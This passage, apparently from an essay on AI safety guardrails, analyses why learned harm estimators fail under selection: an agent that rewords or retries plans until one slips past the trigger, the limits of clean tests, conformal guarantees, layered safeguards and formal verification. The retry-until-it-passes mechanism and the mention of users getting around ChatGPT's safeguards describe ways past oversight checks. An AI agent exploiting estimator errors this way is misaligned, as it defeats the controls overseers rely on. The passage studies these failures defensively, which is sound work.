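An agent might have 1,000 possible actions, each with a true harm probability of 0.01, which is ten times the tolerance. Suppose the trigger is 0.001 and the estimates have the same errors as in the table, independently for each action. An action then passes only if its estimate is more than ten times too low. This happens about 1.07% of the time, so about 11 actions pass, and whichever one the agent takes has a 1% chance of causing harm.

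The estimator in this example overestimates risk on average, because errors of this kind can raise an estimate by much more than they can lower it. The average estimate is 0.0165, which is 65% too high. A developer who compared average estimates with average outcomes would conclude that the estimator was cautious.

A single action of this kind gets through about 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one gets through rises to 10% with ten actions, 66% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. An agent with only one plan could reword it, and if each version received an independent error, 65 versions would give it an even chance of passing. A planner that drops blocked plans and tries again will have the same effect, even without any intent to deceive.

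*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in ordinary decision-making. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated. With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This rises to 2.0 with 30 options and 3.2 with 1,000.

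The curse weakens when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives an average disappointment of 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. (A simulation error had made the first of these figures 0.22 in the original.)

A guardrail benefits in the same way if the agent has safe options. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions have a true harm probability of only 0.0001. About 99 of these pass, along with about 10 of the dangerous ones, and the average risk of the actions that pass is just under 0.001. An agent that chose among them at random would stay within the tolerance. But if the dangerous actions also offered the highest rewards, as in the exploding bandit, the agent would choose one of them and face a risk of 0.01.

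Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, extends the result to any uncertain option that someone accepts because its estimate passes a threshold, which is how a guardrail accepts an action. The fixed threshold makes the problem worse in one respect, because excessive optimism leads the guardrail to allow actions it should block. An optimizer that overestimates the value of its choice may still be making the best choice available, as Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse*.

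Smith and Winkler correct for this by using Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards a typical value. Suppose the true probabilities of the proposed actions vary around 0.01 as widely as the errors do. Then an estimate of 0.001 corresponds to an average true probability of about 0.004, and the trigger has to fall to about 0.00006. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar correction to online experiments, where companies overestimate the benefits of the versions they launch because they choose the ones that tested best.

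An exact posterior predictive already includes this adjustment. If the prior is right and the agent has no information that the estimator lacks, then 0.1% of the actions with a 0.001 probability of harm will cause harm, however the agent selects them. An amortized network lacks this protection because its errors aren't part of the posterior and an agent can end up selecting for them.

To restore the protection, the designers need to know how the errors are distributed, especially the largest ones. In batches of 1,000 actions, each with a true risk of 0.01, a trigger of 0.0002 would let through about one action in every 20 batches. If the errors had the same standard deviation but followed a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, about two actions would pass in every batch. Averaging the logarithms of estimates from four networks with independent errors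 would halve the standard deviation. At a trigger of 0.001, this would cut the number of actions that pass per batch from 11 to about 0.002. Averaging would not remove any errors the networks share.

### What a clean test can show

A developer could test the guardrail and count its failures instead of modelling the errors. If the guardrail fails on a fraction f of cases, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so a test with no failures gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or 4.7 million with one failure.

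Kaur applies this rule to safety benchmarks. By this rule, a model that gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has a failure rate below 0.57% on such prompts. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of that size would find no failures 95% of the time. Benchmarks detect common failures much more reliably. If a model failed on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts would find at least one failure 95% of the time.

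Even three million trials provide fairly little information about the guardrail's misses if most requests are harmless. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the test would include only about 30 harmful requests. If the guardrail catches all 30, we can conclude only that it misses less than about 10% of harmful requests.

The trials also have to be independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so a test would need 5.7 million prompts to provide as much information as three million independent ones.

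Running more trials doesn't correct for drawing them from the wrong distribution. Kaur points out that all the failures could lie in a region that makes up almost none of the test but almost all of the real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They might still represent real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those to compare them with.

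Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. But the campaign's success rates have to be measured on systems known to be unsafe or acceptable, and there may be no such systems for a new kind of catastrophe.

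A developer may also worry about kinds of failure that no one has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats these like undiscovered animal species. A naturalist can estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species from how often new ones have turned up so far. The method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test session reveals a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary confidence limit doesn't stay valid if the developer recalculates it after every session and stops at the first good result, because the developer is then selecting a lucky error, much as the agent does.

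On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave tighter limits than a standard estimator, even one that allowed for only a single check. The method assumes that the sessions come from the same distribution as real use, or from one that differs in a known way, and that the developer can recognise a failure after seeing it. Its limit applies only to how often new failures occur, so a developer who stops testing at a limit of one in 10,000 may have missed the most harmful kind.

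### Guarantees that hold on average

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee for any estimator, however inaccurate. Barber, Candès and colleagues describe a simple version in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). The user holds back some cases, measures the estimator's errors on them, and uses one of the larger errors as a margin. With 99 held-back cases, the margin for 95% coverage is the 95th smallest error. A new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is within the margin at least 95% of the time. This requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

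Designers can use the same idea to set a guardrail's trigger. They collect 99 harmful actions and place the trigger at the lowest estimate among them. The guardrail then misses a new harmful action from the same source only if it scores lower than all 99, which has a probability of at most 1%. This limit holds without knowing k and even if the estimator is poor, though a poor estimator makes the trigger very low, so the guardrail blocks many harmless actions. A miss rate of 0.1% requires 999 harmful examples, and one in a million requires 999,999.

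*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2022) generalises the method to other losses, provided the loss never rises as the setting becomes stricter. One such loss is the share of harmful actions that the guardrail misses. The designers choose the least strict setting at which the average loss on the held-back cases, plus a small correction, is below their limit. This keeps the expected loss on a new case below the limit too.

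That expectation is an average over all cases, so it has the same weakness as average calibration. In Barber and colleagues' example, a doctor's 95% prediction intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25. A guardrail with a 1% miss rate could likewise miss every instance of a rare kind of harm.

A guarantee for each input would be better, but it is impossible without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem that, when inputs vary continuously, any method with guaranteed coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must give intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. The sample almost never contains the exact input, and unless we assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes, the data don't constrain the outcome there. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar results for the average outcome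 at each input. When the outcome is harm or no harm, that average is the probability of harm, which a harm estimator tries to return.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee that covers only groups above a certain size. A simple way to achieve it is to require a much lower overall error rate. If the guardrail must miss at most 10% of any group that makes up at least 1% of harmful actions, an overall miss rate of 0.1% is enough. They prove that for prediction intervals no method can do much better than this simple one. For groups as rare as one in 100,000 harmful actions, the overall miss rate would have to be one in a million, which again requires about a million harmful examples.

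More is possible with further assumptions. Barber and colleagues build a method for groups of similar inputs, such as patients close in age and symptoms. Guardrail designers could also collect 99 examples of each kind of harm they can name and set a separate trigger for each, but kinds of harm that nobody has named would not get this protection.

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends risk control to the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. If one action in 1,000 causes harm, the harm rate within the worst 1% is 10%. This lets designers put more weight on severe outcomes, but the cases still have to be exchangeable. An agent that selects its actions breaks that condition, because its actions are no longer a random draw from the kind used to set the trigger. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) deals with this by adjusting the agent instead of the trigger. It uses data from an agent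 already known to be safe to decide how the new agent may distribute its actions.

### Using the estimator as one layer

These limits are compatible with two views of how a learned estimator can be useful. One is that no single safeguard has to be reliable enough on its own if there are several. Three safeguards that each miss 1% of harmful actions would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. A company might combine a harm estimator with restricted permissions, a human reviewer and a way to undo actions.

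Independence between the layers is a very strong assumption here. Suppose a developer tests three layers on 300 harmful actions and each layer catches all of them. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on each layer's miss rate, and multiplying the three limits gives one in a million. But the same 300 actions also test the combination directly, and that test supports a limit of only 1%. The remaining factor of 10,000 comes from assuming independence. If one harmful action in 1,000 is of a kind that all three layers miss, the combined miss rate is at least 0.1%, which is a thousand times higher than one in a million.

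The assumption is more plausible when the layers use different information. Three language models that read the same request may all misjudge it, but a limit on an agent's spending works even if every model is wrong. That limit may still stop an agent that has found an action whose risk the estimator underestimates.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds favours a portfolio of methods and would rather have developers examine threats directly, by listing what worries them and arguing why each would or wouldn't be a problem. Practical experience gives this view some support. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that monitoring an agent while it runs is the most mature way to check its plans and the only one with demonstrated use in production. However, the guarantees from monitoring cover only one or a few steps. In one study of agents that carry out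 transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to a safely completed task.

On this view, good evidence for a guardrail would come from testing all its layers together, including against attacks by skilled people who know how the layers work. Near misses in real use would also help, because they are more common than harms. If the second layer regularly catches what the first one misses, the developer learns how often the two fail together. A single kind of harmful action that passes every layer would be strong evidence against the guardrail.

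### Checking actions against an explicit model

The other view is that when the stakes are high enough, developers should have to prove a limit on the risk. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a system with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proven limit applies to every input the model covers, so it doesn't get weaker where inputs are rare.

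Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, because people may fail to find serious flaws and conditions may change. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Theory can also greatly improve safety. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better understanding of engineering has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

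Their paper also overrates a clean test when it suggests that an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit is about one failure per 333,000 miles. A car that averaged exactly one failure per million miles would complete such a test without a failure 37% of the time.

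The main objection is that a proof covers only a model of the world. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing. The engineers formally verified that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof about the landing itself, and software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the approach moves the problem into the world model, whose accuracy someone still has to establish.

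Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong in the dangerous direction. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not the exact value. A monitor can then compare the real system with the model and switch to a simpler, safer controller if they don't match. Agustin Martinez Suñe, in a comment on Dickson's post, adds that the aim is a measurable limit on the risk, not a failure rate of zero.

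This is a good answer to the objection that the model has to be perfect, but too much vagueness makes a guardrail block harmless actions, just as a very low threshold does. For example, if an action's true risk is 0.00001 but the lowest upper bound anyone can prove is 0.01, a guardrail with a tolerance of 0.001 will block it. A commenter on Ammann's post doubts that anyone can build models that are vague enough to be safe and precise enough to be useful, though the commenter strongly supports monitoring.

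The specification can also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that when researchers translate safety rules from ordinary language into formal logic, the results are usually well formed but often don't mean what the original rules meant. In those cases, a verifier would prove compliance with the wrong rule.

The two views are closer than they appear. Ammann distinguishes proofs that a statement is true, proven limits on a probability, and proofs that an estimate will approach such a limit with enough computation. The definition in the paper by Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues covers all three. Scientist AI's convergence argument is closest to the third kind, which Ammann acknowledges is weaker because a particular estimate may be wrong if the calculation has missed a possibility. If someone proved a maximum for k, a learned estimator could meet a higher standard, and the division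 at the start of this section would give a sound trigger.

Supporters of verification would want a proof that outsiders can check and evidence that the world model errs only on the side of caution. The proof settles the mathematics, but the evidence about the model has to come from observation, so the 3/n rule applies to it too. If a monitor records three million independent situations and none exceeds the model's limits, the rule puts the model's error rate below one in a million for situations of that kind. A model based on well-tested physics starts with much more support than this because its laws have held in many other settings, but a model of how people will use a chatbot's answer lacks that support.

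The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a research programme on this approach, which Dalrymple initially directed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the programme stopped funding specialised AI to use its proof tools because general models were improving so fast that they would soon be able to do much of that work. The programme decided to broaden the tools instead. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems such as power grids. A firewall suits this approach because its designers can state exactly which messages it should let through.
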